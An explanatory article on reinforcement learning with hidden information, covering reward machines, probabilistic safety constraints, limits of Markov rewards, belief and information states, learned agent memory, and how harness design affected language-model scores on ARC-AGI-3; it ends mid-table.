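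The description does not specify whether the agent must collect the key or the shield first, but the automaton requires the key first. Suppose each event marks only the moment of collection, and the automaton stays in the same state when an event occurs out of order. An agent that picks up the shield first and cannot pick it up again never gets past the second state. An automaton that accepts either order needs six states. A designer can catch such mistakes by running the automaton on a few sample histories before training.

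Alinejad and colleagues report gains of 40–60% in sample efficiency over earlier methods. Their system also reuses what agents learned on several related tasks, so the figure does not measure the quality of the automata.

### Staying safe for a whole run

A two-state automaton can also express a safety requirement with no time limit. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) require that the probability of ever leaving a safe set is at most ε. Counting unsafe steps would not measure this probability. If 1% of runs are unsafe for 100 steps each, the average is one unsafe step per run. If half of runs are unsafe for one step each, the average is lower, at 0.5, although far more runs leave the safe set.

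Their solution adds a variable ξ, which starts at 1, drops to 0 at the first violation and stays there. A second variable,

ψₜ₊₁ = ξₜ − ξₜ₊₁

equals 1 only on the step of the first violation. Over a whole run, the ψ values add up to 1 if the system ever left the safe set and to 0 otherwise, so their expected sum is the probability of a violation. The requirement is now a limit on an ordinary expected sum. A third variable stores γᵗ, because the operating costs are discounted and the safety requirement is not.

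After the first violation, ψ stays at 0, so the safety requirement gives the agent no further reason to return to the safe set. This is appropriate if the first violation destroys the system, but not for a patient's blood pressure, where a second emergency matters as much as the first.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

Each repair so far has enlarged the state and then defined a reward or a cost on it. Abel and colleagues study what a reward can express when the state stays fixed. They define a task in three ways:

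- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.
- **An ordering of policies.** Their expected returns must follow the designer's ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The returns of fixed-length sequences of states and actions must follow the ranking.

Each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. For instance, a robot visits the east ward and then the west ward, and must leave linen at one and meals at the other, either way round. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for leaving linen and meals in the east, and y₁ and y₂ the discounted rewards for leaving them in the west. The returns are

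- x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁ for the two acceptable policies
- x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂ for the two unacceptable ones.

The two acceptable policies have the same total return as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. If the state includes one extra bit that records what the robot left in the east, the designer can reward the second delivery only when it differs from the first.

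Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards:

V = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

where ρ(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows.

1. List the fringe, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
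2. Compute ρ for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Use linear programming to find rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and every fringe policy a value at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible.
4. If ε is above 0, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that no suitable reward exists.

Checking the fringe is enough because a series of single-state improvements can turn any policy into an optimal one. A series that starts at an unacceptable policy must pass through the fringe, so the starting policy cannot be better than the fringe policy the series reaches. In the linen example, both unacceptable policies are on the fringe, and adding their two conditions gives 2ε ≤ 0.

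The algorithm is fast relative to the length of its input, but the input can be very long. With 20 states and four actions, there are about a trillion deterministic policies to classify. The answer also applies only to the environment the designer specified. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

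*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a suitable reward always exists if the task is just to follow one particular deterministic policy. The designer can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other, but must already have the policy to do so.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from preferences between histories and between lotteries that yield one of several histories. It shows that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

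- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
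- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility u for every history, such that a better lottery has a higher average utility. A designer could then use the change in u at each step as the reward, but calculating it may require the entire history. The fifth condition removes that need, because it gives

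u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where the reward r depends only on the latest step. The discount factor may vary from step to step.

The coffee task violates the fifth condition if each step records only current events. Without a request, bringing coffee is worse than waiting because it carries a penalty. After a request, bringing coffee is better. Adding the request step therefore reverses the preference, so γ(t) would have to be negative. If each step also records whether a request is open, a delivery with an open request is a different step from a delivery without one, and the conflict disappears. The linen task violates the condition in the same way, and the same change fixes it.

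Adding memory to the state cannot fix a violation of the first four conditions, because those conditions apply to whole histories, which already contain everything the agent could remember.

### Which limits remain

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just put the right one first, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. They prove that, with the states fixed, a reward can do this for an objective built from several expected returns only if the objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of those returns. They also show that most risk-sensitive tasks have no such reward. The table gives results for the same requirement when the designer can add memory to the state.

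| Objective | Suitable reward with a larger state? | What to add, or what fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee on request | Yes | One bit |
| Different actions in two states | Yes | One bit |
| Expected utility of the total | Yes | The stock |
| Smaller of two totals in each episode | Yes | Both totals |
| Smaller of two expected totals | No | Independence |
| Average total minus a variance penalty | No | Independence |
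| Limit on an expected cost | No | Independence |
| Strict priority of one expected total over another | No | Continuity |
| Goals that the designer cannot compare | No | Completeness |
| Always being able to return to the start | Not with memory alone | Depends on what the agent could do |

Suppose a designer scores policies by their average total minus four times the variance of that total. A policy that always totals 0 scores 0, and one that always totals 1 scores 1. A fair coin toss between them scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is lower than either. An average of utilities can't be lower than every utility in it, so no reward produces this ranking. Scoring policies by the smaller of two expected totals also fails, because a coin toss can then score higher than both of its outcomes. Totals of (4, 0) and (0, 4) each score 0, but a fair coin toss between them averages (2, 2) and scores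 2.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* nevertheless presents a variance penalty as a problem that a larger state can fix. In its example, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward. An agent that remembers the first reward can follow this policy, and a designer can write a reward that makes the policy optimal. That reward does not rank all the other policies by their penalised averages, so the example passes a weaker test than Skalse and Abate's.

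Limits on an expected cost fail because mixing two plans with the same third plan can reverse the preference between them. Suppose plan X delivers ten parcels and exceeds the energy budget by one unit, while plan Y delivers two parcels and uses exactly the budget. If average energy use must stay within budget, Y is better. Plan Z delivers nothing and uses one unit less than the budget. If X and Y are each mixed half and half with Z, both mixtures stay within budget on average, but the mixture with X is better because it averages five parcels and the mixture with Y averages one.

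Engineers often handle such a limit by penalizing the limited quantity and adjusting the penalty's weight until the limit holds. Cordiano and colleagues treat the probability of a violation this way. A suitable weight can lead to the right policy, but it may need to change with the environment. Strict priorities can be handled similarly. In a finite environment, a large enough weight on the first goal selects the right policy, even though no weight reproduces the whole ranking.

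Skalse and Abate call the table's last type of objective modal. The objective "You should always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, but a history contains only its past behaviour. A robot could have the same history in two buildings even if a door has locked behind it in only one of them. A designer who knows the building can penalise entering any room with no way back, but that reward may be wrong in another building.

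## Hidden facts: belief states and information states

In the coffee task, the robot could work out the missing bit from events it had observed. It often cannot work out whether somebody has locked a door, because everything it has seen so far may be consistent with the door being locked or unlocked. It can then only estimate how likely the door is to be locked, and either act on that estimate or look for more evidence.

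In a POMDP, the agent receives observations instead of the environment state w. A POMDP extends an MDP with a set of possible observations and an observation function p(o | w′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state w′. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) divide the agent into a state estimator and a policy. The state estimator turns the history into a belief b, which assigns a probability b(w) to every environment state, and the policy uses b to choose an action.

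### Updating a belief

Suppose the agent has belief b and takes action a. Before it looks at the new observation, the probability that it has arrived in w′ is

Σ p(w′ | w, a) b(w)

where the sum is over all previous states w. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of the observation in w′ and divides by the overall probability of the observation:

b′(w′) = p(o | w′, a) · Σ p(w′ | w, a) b(w) / Pr(o | b, a)

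The denominator is the same for every w′ and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The update depends only on the old belief, the last action and the latest observation, so the agent can discard all earlier actions and observations.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four cells in a row. The agent can recognise the goal, which is the third cell from the west, but the other three cells look identical. A move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts in one of the three ordinary cells, each equally likely. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief from west to east is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second such move, it is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, even though it has seen only identical cells, because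 it would probably have reached the goal by now if it had started in either of the other two.

### The tiger problem

In the standard teaching example, which *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) uses for its simplicity, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening either door starts a new round, with the tiger behind a random door.

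With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. After one report from the left, the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there, and opening the right door is worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

After a second report from the left, the belief rises to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97, and opening the right door is worth about +6.7. If the second report comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

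The most probable state is the same after one report from the left as after two. An agent that stored only this best guess could not tell the two cases apart, although it should keep listening in the first and may open the door in the second. The best action depends on how uncertain the agent is, so its state representation has to include that uncertainty.

Listening never finds the treasure, but it can improve later decisions. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information as the expected reward from an information-gathering action minus that from the best alternative. Take a belief of 0.85 with two steps left. A further report agrees with the first with probability 0.745, so listening is worth

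−1 + 0.745 × 6.7 + 0.255 × (−1) = 3.7

where the last −1 is the cost of listening again if the reports conflict. Opening a door now is worth −6.5 − 1 = −7.5, since the agent would start a new round with one step left and could do no better than listen. The value of information is therefore about 11.2.

How sure the agent must be before opening a door also depends on how many steps are left. Kaelbling and colleagues show that with one step left, it should open a door if its belief exceeds 0.90. With two or three steps left, it should always listen, however sure it is, because opening a door early would leave too little time to locate the next tiger. With more steps left, it should open a door immediately if it is sure enough.

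In the endless, discounted version, the best policy from a fresh start is to listen until one side is two reports ahead. On average this takes 2.7 reports and earns 6.7 − 2.7 = 4.0 per round. Waiting for a lead of three would earn 5.2 per round, but rounds would take longer, so the average reward per step would fall from 1.08 to 0.98.

Some approximate solvers never choose to listen in the tiger problem, because they value each action as if the agent will know the true state when it acts. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) examines these solvers in a version of the problem where opening a door at random is worth 50 and listening, which reveals the tiger's location for a penalty of 1, is worth 99. The solvers assign a value of 100 to opening a door, because an agent that knew where the tiger was would always choose correctly, so they open one at random.

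Training an agent to imitate an expert that sees the environment state has the same drawback. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023) explain in *Informed POMDP* that the best policy under partial observability may need actions that reduce uncertainty, which such an expert has no reason to take. An expert that sees the tiger never listens, so an agent that imitates it doesn't learn to listen.

### When the belief is sufficient

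The belief is a sufficient representation for maximising the expected sum of rewards, a result that goes back to the control theorist Karl Åström in 1965. Given the belief, the rest of the history says nothing more about the current environment state. The belief therefore predicts the expected reward of each action, Σ b(w)R(w, a), and the probability of each next observation. Since the observation determines the next belief, the beliefs themselves have the Markov property, and the Bellman equation applies to them:

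V(b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(w)R(w, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

The first sum is over environment states and the second over observations.

Kaelbling and colleagues remark that the agent here seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that if the agent's model of the environment is correct, its beliefs match the true probabilities, so the expected rewards are correct too. This is not guaranteed if the model is wrong. An agent that assumes its hearing is 99% reliable when it is only 85% reliable will open a door after one report, expecting a reward of 8.9 but getting −6.5 on average.

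For other objectives, the belief may need to cover more than the environment state. If the objective is an expected utility of the total reward, the agent also needs the stock of accumulated reward. An agent that observes its rewards can calculate the stock exactly and store it beside the belief. If the rewards are hidden, as they may be for a robot that loses its reward sensors after training, the belief must cover the environment state and the stock jointly.

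Separate beliefs about each hidden fact are not enough. Suppose an agent needs 3 points in total and has one step left. A hidden switch is up or down, and the agent's hidden stock of points is 0 or 2, each with probability ½. Action A gives 1 point if the switch is up and 3 if it is down, while action B gives 3 if it is up and 1 if it is down.

| What the history implies | Chance of reaching 3 with A | Chance of reaching 3 with B |
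|---|---|---|
| Stock is 2 if the switch is up, 0 if down | 100% | 50% |
| Stock is 0 if the switch is up, 2 if down | 50% | 100% |

In both rows, the separate probabilities are all ½, so an agent that stores only those probabilities must choose the same way in both. If the two rows are equally common, this agent succeeds 75% of the time, while an agent with a joint belief always succeeds.

Sinha and Mahajan point out that research on reinforcement learning in POMDPs usually relies on the unstated assumption that the agent's observations include its rewards. If the agent instead receives rewards separately, its update rule needs the reward as an additional input: zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁).

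### Keeping less than the full belief

A belief is a complete list of probabilities, and computing it requires a model of the environment. In the tiger problem, the agent can keep a single count instead. The belief starts at 0.5 and depends only on how many more reports have come from one side than from the other, so the agent can track that difference and reset it to zero when it opens a door. Since the best policy acts at a lead of two, the count takes only five values, from −2 to 2. A less reliable sensor requires more memory. If listening were only 65% reliable, the agent would need a lead of five, as Kaelbling and colleagues found, and the count would take eleven values.

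The count is an example of an information state. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define one as a summary zₜ of the history that meets two conditions for every history and action:

- E[rₜ | hₜ, aₜ] = E[rₜ | zₜ, aₜ]
- Pr(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = Pr(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

These are the two conditions, described earlier, under which an agent loses nothing by acting on a summary.

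The proof works backwards from the end of the task. On the last step only the reward matters, and z predicts it by the first condition. One step earlier, an action's value is its expected reward plus the expected value of the next summary. Both depend only on z and the action, and the same argument applies to every earlier step.

An information state does not have to predict the agent's observations. Suppose the hospital robot passes a television whose pictures have no effect on its deliveries. A summary that omits the pictures can meet both conditions, although it cannot predict what the robot will see next. A summary that updates itself from each new observation and predicts both the reward and the next observation always meets both conditions. These properties are often easier to check, but such a summary may contain far more information than the task needs.

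### Summaries made of predictions

A belief assigns probabilities to environment states, which the agent never observes and the designer must define in advance. A predictive state representation does not need these states because it stores the probabilities of future observations instead. Its basic unit is a test, a sequence of actions and the observations that might follow (Hamilton, Fard and Pineau, 2013, *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States*). The test succeeds if the agent takes those actions and receives those observations.

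In the tiger problem, the test "listen, then hear the tiger on the left" succeeds with probability

0.85b + 0.15(1 − b) = 0.15 + 0.7b

where b is the belief that the tiger is on the left. An agent that stores a success probability of 0.745 has in effect stored a belief of 0.85, without any reference to where the tiger is.

In general, imagine a table with a row for every test, a column for every history, and the probability that the test succeeds after that history in each cell. If the table has rank k, then k well-chosen core tests are enough, because the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of theirs. The agent keeps the k predictions in a vector m and updates it with a fixed matrix M for each pair of action and observation:

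m′ = M(a, o) m / Pr(o | m, a)

If a predictive state representation needs k core tests to describe a system, a POMDP needs at least k states, and sometimes more, so the predictive representation can be more compact. An agent can also learn it from recorded actions and observations. Searching for the exact core tests takes too long in all but small problems, so newer methods, including one by Hamilton and colleagues, approximate them. Subramanian and colleagues note that such a representation predicts observations but not necessarily rewards, so a designer using it for control has to check that it predicts both.

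Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptive History Representations*, extend the idea from tests to any kind of question, including those in ordinary language. For a shopping service, the questions might be which of two brands a customer prefers, or how likely the customer is to leave. A summary is a descriptive history representation if it gives the same distribution of answers as the full history for a chosen set of questions. For a belief state, the questions are how likely each state w is, and for a predictive state representation, they are how likely each test is to succeed.

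Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the answers are sufficient for some purpose, such as predicting the value of any policy, the summary is too. Whether the answers are sufficient depends on the questions. In the tiger problem, "How likely is the tiger to be on the left?" is enough, but "Which side is more likely?" is not, because its answer is the same whether the probability of left is 0.85 or 0.97.

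To learn such summaries, they train three components together: an encoder that summarises the history, an answering model that answers questions from the summary alone, and a decision model that acts on the summary. During training, a question generator also has access to what happened later, so it can ask about the future and supply the true answers. A weight λ balances correct answers against reward. They applied the method to film ratings and shopping reviews, using written user profiles as the summaries, and report better recommendations. They acknowledge that it can be difficult to design a generator that asks a sufficient set of questions.

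### The cost of an approximate summary

A learned summary will rarely meet the two conditions exactly. Subramanian and colleagues call one that nearly meets them an approximate information state, and they bound how much return an agent can lose by planning with it. Sinha and Mahajan give the bound for discounted tasks:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · [ ε + γ δ ρ(V) ]

- ε is the error in predicting the expected reward from the summary.
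- δ is the error in predicting the next summary, measured as a distance between the true and the predicted probabilities.
- ρ(V) converts that distance into reward. For the distance that adds up the absolute differences in probability, it is half the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values.
- 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, over which the errors accumulate.
- The factor 2 appears because the errors can make the chosen policy look better than it is and the best policy look worse.

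The errors ε and δ are discounted averages over time, and the error at each step must cover every possible history and action.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the estimated values span their whole possible range. Let ε be 0.01 and δ be 0.02. A δ of 0.02 means that the prediction misplaces 1% of the probability. At γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20 × (0.01 + 0.09) = 2, out of a maximum return of 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 × (0.01 + 0.99) = 200, which is uninformative because the maximum return is only 100. The δ term grows with the square of the effective horizon, because a longer horizon also widens the range of values. Actual losses can be much smaller than this worst case.

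The bound can still guide training, since an agent can estimate both errors from its own experience. Subramanian and colleagues train a neural memory to reduce a weighted sum of ε² and δ² as well as to earn reward. Sinha and Mahajan report that this significantly improved results in larger and more complicated grid worlds, but made no measurable difference when the agent's value estimator could already see the environment state during training.

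### Policies for an insufficient agent state

When the agent state is an information state, some fixed, deterministic policy is optimal. But a designer may have to use an agent state that is not an information state, such as the last four camera images, and the best policy for that state may need to change over time or randomise.

Sinha and Mahajan use an endless row of positions to show how a policy can benefit from changing over time. The agent observes only its position's colour, which is one of two. The correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. One action is correct at positions 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with widening gaps, and the other is correct everywhere else. The colours do not reveal which action is correct. At γ = 0.9, the best fixed deterministic policy earns 4.0. Nothing in the task is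 random, so a policy that chooses actions by time step can be correct at every step and earn 10. The clock supplies the information missing from the observations, as in the Last Moment problem.

In another of their examples, the agent observes nothing, and the best fixed policy chooses one of two actions with a probability of about 0.39. However, Sinha and Mahajan prove that randomising has no further benefit if the policy can change over time. They consider a designer who plans the policy for every step in advance. At each step, the designer can calculate the joint distribution of environment and agent states and use it to choose a rule that maps agent states to actions. The best deterministic rule always has at least as high a value as any randomised rule.

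At the identical hospital junctions, for example, the robot can turn left on odd-numbered steps and right on even-numbered ones instead of tossing a coin. If a wrong turn takes one step and returns the robot to the same spot, it needs at most two tries and doesn't have to remember its last turn.

An insufficient agent state also affects learning. In an MDP, Q-learning converges to the same values however the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Sinha and Mahajan show that with an insufficient agent state, these values depend on exploration. If the robot reaches junction A 70% of the time while exploring, it learns that turning left succeeds 70% of the time. If it mostly reaches junction B, it learns that turning right is better. Both estimates are correct for the robot's experience, but they may be wrong for the policy it adopts afterwards.

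### How hard planning becomes

Even with a perfect model, finding the best policy for a POMDP can take an impractical amount of computation. A complete plan specifies a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four.

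Each plan's value is a linear function of the belief, so the best value at each belief lies on the upper edge of these lines. A planner can discard any line that never reaches that edge. In the tiger problem with two steps left, only 5 of the 27 plans remain. The edge curves upwards towards both ends because a nearly certain agent can choose better actions. *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses this convex shape to guide the training of neural networks.

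Discarding plans does not remove the difficulty in general. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that in a single update the number of lines can grow exponentially with the number of observations, and that identifying all the useful ones is intractable. Planning for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Hauskrecht also cites a 1999 proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that, for tasks without a time limit, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability.

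These results concern the worst case. Subramanian and colleagues list several kinds of problem where a much smaller information state replaces the full belief.

| Problem | What the agent needs to keep |
|---|---|
| The agent observes the state, but several steps late | The last state it received and its actions since |
| The state is a number, and everything works the same way on both sides of zero | The distance from zero |
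| A machine wears out, and the agent can pay to inspect it | The machine's condition after the last inspection, repair or replacement, and the time since |
| Linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs | The average of the belief |

Delays can still multiply the number of information states. With four actions and a delay of three steps, there are 64 possible action sequences for every state the agent might have received.

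In the last row of the table, a single best estimate is enough, unlike in the tiger problem. The designer can calculate in advance how the uncertainty in such a system will change, whatever the agent does or observes, so the agent does not need to track it. Engineers use this result when they steer a vehicle from noisy position readings.

The machine in the third row is useful for learning because its information state does not depend on how fast the machine wears out or what repairs cost. An agent that does not know these numbers cannot compute a belief, but it can record the last known condition and count the steps since. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then find the best policy.

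## Learned memory, from recurrent networks to language-model context

For a machine that wears out, a designer can work out in advance which two facts to keep. In most tasks nobody knows what the agent will need to remember, so the agent has to learn U, the rule that updates the agent state at each step.

This is harder than learning to act on a state that somebody else has designed. The hospital robot gets no reward for remembering the fire extinguisher until it reaches the junction. Before that, it cannot tell from the reward that the bit is worth keeping.

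### Frames, recurrent networks and transformers

The simplest approach leaves U fixed. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing network received the last four screen images together, because a single image shows where a ball is but not where it is going. At 15 images a second, four images cover about a quarter of a second, and the agent has no access to anything older.

A recurrent neural network learns U instead. Its agent state is a list of numbers, and at each step the network computes a new list from the old one and the latest observation. Recurrent Q-networks, which also date from 2015, use Q-learning to train this memory together with the action values. The list can in principle hold a fact indefinitely, but the correction for a wrong turn tends to fade as it passes back through every update between the extinguisher and the junction.

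A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, keeps the recent observations themselves and learns which ones to use. Any observation still in the network's context window can therefore directly affect the current decision, however many steps ago it occurred.

World models train the memory to predict future observations and rewards, and the agent can then practise on predicted episodes. Prediction provides a training signal at every step, but it may also fill the memory with details irrelevant to the task, such as the pictures on the hospital television.

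### How far back to remember, and how far back to assign credit

An agent may fail a long task because it forgot something or because it never learned which of its early actions mattered. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a length for each of these two problems.

- The **memory length** of a policy is the smallest number of recent observations, with the actions between them, that determines what the policy does next.
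- The **credit-assignment length** is the smallest n for which the best action has earned strictly more reward after n steps than any worse action, in the situation where this takes longest.

The robot described earlier can deliver one parcel in 10 steps or load a trolley and deliver five in 200. Without discounting, loading the trolley looks no better than delivering the single parcel for the first 9 steps and worse from step 10 to step 199, so the credit-assignment length is 200. The memory length may be only 1, because the robot can see the full trolley it is pushing.

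Ni and colleagues also prove that the best policy never needs a longer memory than predicting the reward and the next observation would take. The memory lengths for those two predictions are easier to work out from a task's rules, but the limit they give can be far too high. In the Repeat First task, the agent must keep repeating the first item it saw. The reward depends on an observation that may be hundreds of steps old, but the agent needs only two steps of memory because it can copy its own last action.

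The table gives the team's estimates for four tasks, at the largest size anyone had used.

| Task | Memory length of the best policy | Credit-assignment length |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat First | 2 | 1 |
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | 1 |
| Delayed Catch | 1 | 280 |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | 500 |

Ni and colleagues designed the two mazes themselves because many earlier benchmarks meant to test one ability also tested the other. In both mazes, a clue near the start shows which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. In the passive version, the agent sees the clue immediately, and any wrong move immediately reduces its reward. In the active version, the agent must take a detour to see the clue, and the detour increases its reward only at the end.

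Transformers could use observations from 1,500 steps earlier, but they did not improve long-term credit assignment. They also needed a lot of data even on some tasks with short dependencies. A longer context window therefore helps an agent use information it has already observed, but does little to teach it to seek out that information.

### Training a memory to predict its own next value

Subramanian and colleagues' method of penalising a memory's prediction errors gives it a training signal at every step. A small extra network predicts the reward and the memory's own next value. For the second prediction, a simple penalty is

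‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

where ẑₜ₊₁ is the prediction from zₜ and aₜ, and zₜ₊₁ is what U actually produces from the next observation.

When the robot reaches the junction, its agent state must include the bit "extinguisher seen" to predict the reward for turning left. The agent state one step earlier must also include the bit to predict the agent state at the junction. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the moment when the robot passes the extinguisher. Each step of the argument compares only two neighbouring states, so learning does not have to propagate a correction through the whole corridor at once.

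Self-prediction alone fails because a memory that is always zero predicts itself perfectly. The reward term rules this out at the junction, where an all-zero memory predicts a reward of ½ but the actual reward is 0 or 1. If rewards are rare, though, the network can easily settle on an all-zero memory for most of training. Engineers commonly treat zₜ₊₁ as a fixed target during each update, so that the network cannot reduce the error just by making the target easier to predict.

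### Memory traces

A memory can also be much simpler than a neural network. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, keep an exponential moving average of the observations:

zₜ₊₁ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)oₜ₊₁

with λ between 0 and 1. If there are two possible observations, coded 0 and 1, a window of the last 20 can take about a million different values, and an agent with a table has to learn about each one separately. The trace is one number.

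At λ = ½, the trace loses no information, because its binary digits record the whole sequence of observations. But older observations affect the trace less. At λ = 0.9, an extinguisher that the robot passed 20 steps ago changes the trace by only 0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.012. If the value is 1 with the extinguisher and 0 without it, the value estimate has to rise from 0 to 1 across that tiny gap, and learning such a steep function takes a lot of data.

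Eberhard and colleagues prove bounds on how much data an agent needs to evaluate a fixed policy from recorded experience, using value estimates with limited steepness. They find a close connection between traces and windows, and show that traces need far less data in certain environments. In their experiments, traces were also effective for learning to act.

### A test for a memory that leaves something out

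A designer cannot tell from a recurrent network or a trace alone whether it has kept enough information. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, note that recurrent networks trained only for reward address missing information implicitly. They propose a direct test that compares two ways of estimating the same value.

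One is Monte Carlo estimation, which averages the returns that actually followed each observation. The other is one-step temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), which bootstraps from the estimated value of the next observation. TD(0) relies on the Markov property, and Monte Carlo estimation does not. A method called TD(λ) covers the range between them, with TD(0) at one end and Monte Carlo at λ = 1. The λ-discrepancy is the difference between the values at two settings of λ. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the memory trace.)

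Allen and colleagues illustrate the test with a T-maze where the agent starts on a blue or a red square with equal probability. Suppose the reward of 1 at the junction is up after a blue start and down after a red start, and there is no discounting. The agent has no memory and goes up with probability q.

| Starting square | Monte Carlo value | TD(0) value |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | q | ½ |
| Red | 1 − q | ½ |

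The junction looks the same after either start, so its estimated value is ½. TD(0) passes that value back along the corridor to both starting squares. Monte Carlo estimation averages the full returns from each starting square, so its estimates for blue and red differ. If the agent state includes the starting colour, the two methods agree.

In this maze, the discrepancy is |q − ½|, which is zero for an agent that tosses a fair coin at the junction. Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero in every MDP and almost always above zero in a broad class of POMDPs, so coincidences like the coin toss are rare in that class.

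The Monte Carlo and TD(0) values can differ even when the agent does not need more memory to act well. Suppose the maze had only one exit and the colour showed whether the prize there was 1 or 3. The Monte Carlo values would be 1 and 3 and both TD(0) values would be 2, even though the agent would have no choice to make. The test detects missing information about value, but a designer still has to ask whether that information would change the agent's actions.

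The discrepancy can also be used in training. Allen and colleagues built an agent with two recurrent value networks that use different values of λ, and penalised the difference between their estimates alongside the usual losses. On large, difficult POMDPs, this agent often did significantly better than one with a single value network, and never did worse.

### When the agent state is text

An agent can also choose what to remember. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), who also developed reward machines, studied an agent that takes two actions at each step, one to change the environment and one to change an external memory that it can read on the next step. If the memory can hold enough, a policy that uses only the latest observation and the memory's contents can perform as well as any other. Earlier binary memories had worked poorly, but the team found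 other forms of memory that outperformed both them and a standard recurrent network.

Language-model agents use text for the same purpose. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a task, so what it has learned about the task must be in its context (the text it receives before each step) or somewhere it can look it up. The context may include instructions, past actions and their results, notes, and the private reasoning the model wrote before earlier actions.

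The harness is the software that assembles the context and carries out the model's actions. The harness and the model together implement U. Once the record outgrows the context window, the harness can drop the oldest messages (rolling truncation) or have the model write a shorter summary and continue from that (context compaction).

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. It scores models on how few actions they need compared with human players. A model is given the current level but is never shown its score or told how it will be scored.

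OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

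OpenAI ran the same model with its reasoning retained and compaction instead of truncation. The model's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

In September, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested a newer OpenAI model under two harnesses of its own, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table shows scores and total costs (to the nearest thousand dollars) on the semi-private set of games for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

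| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
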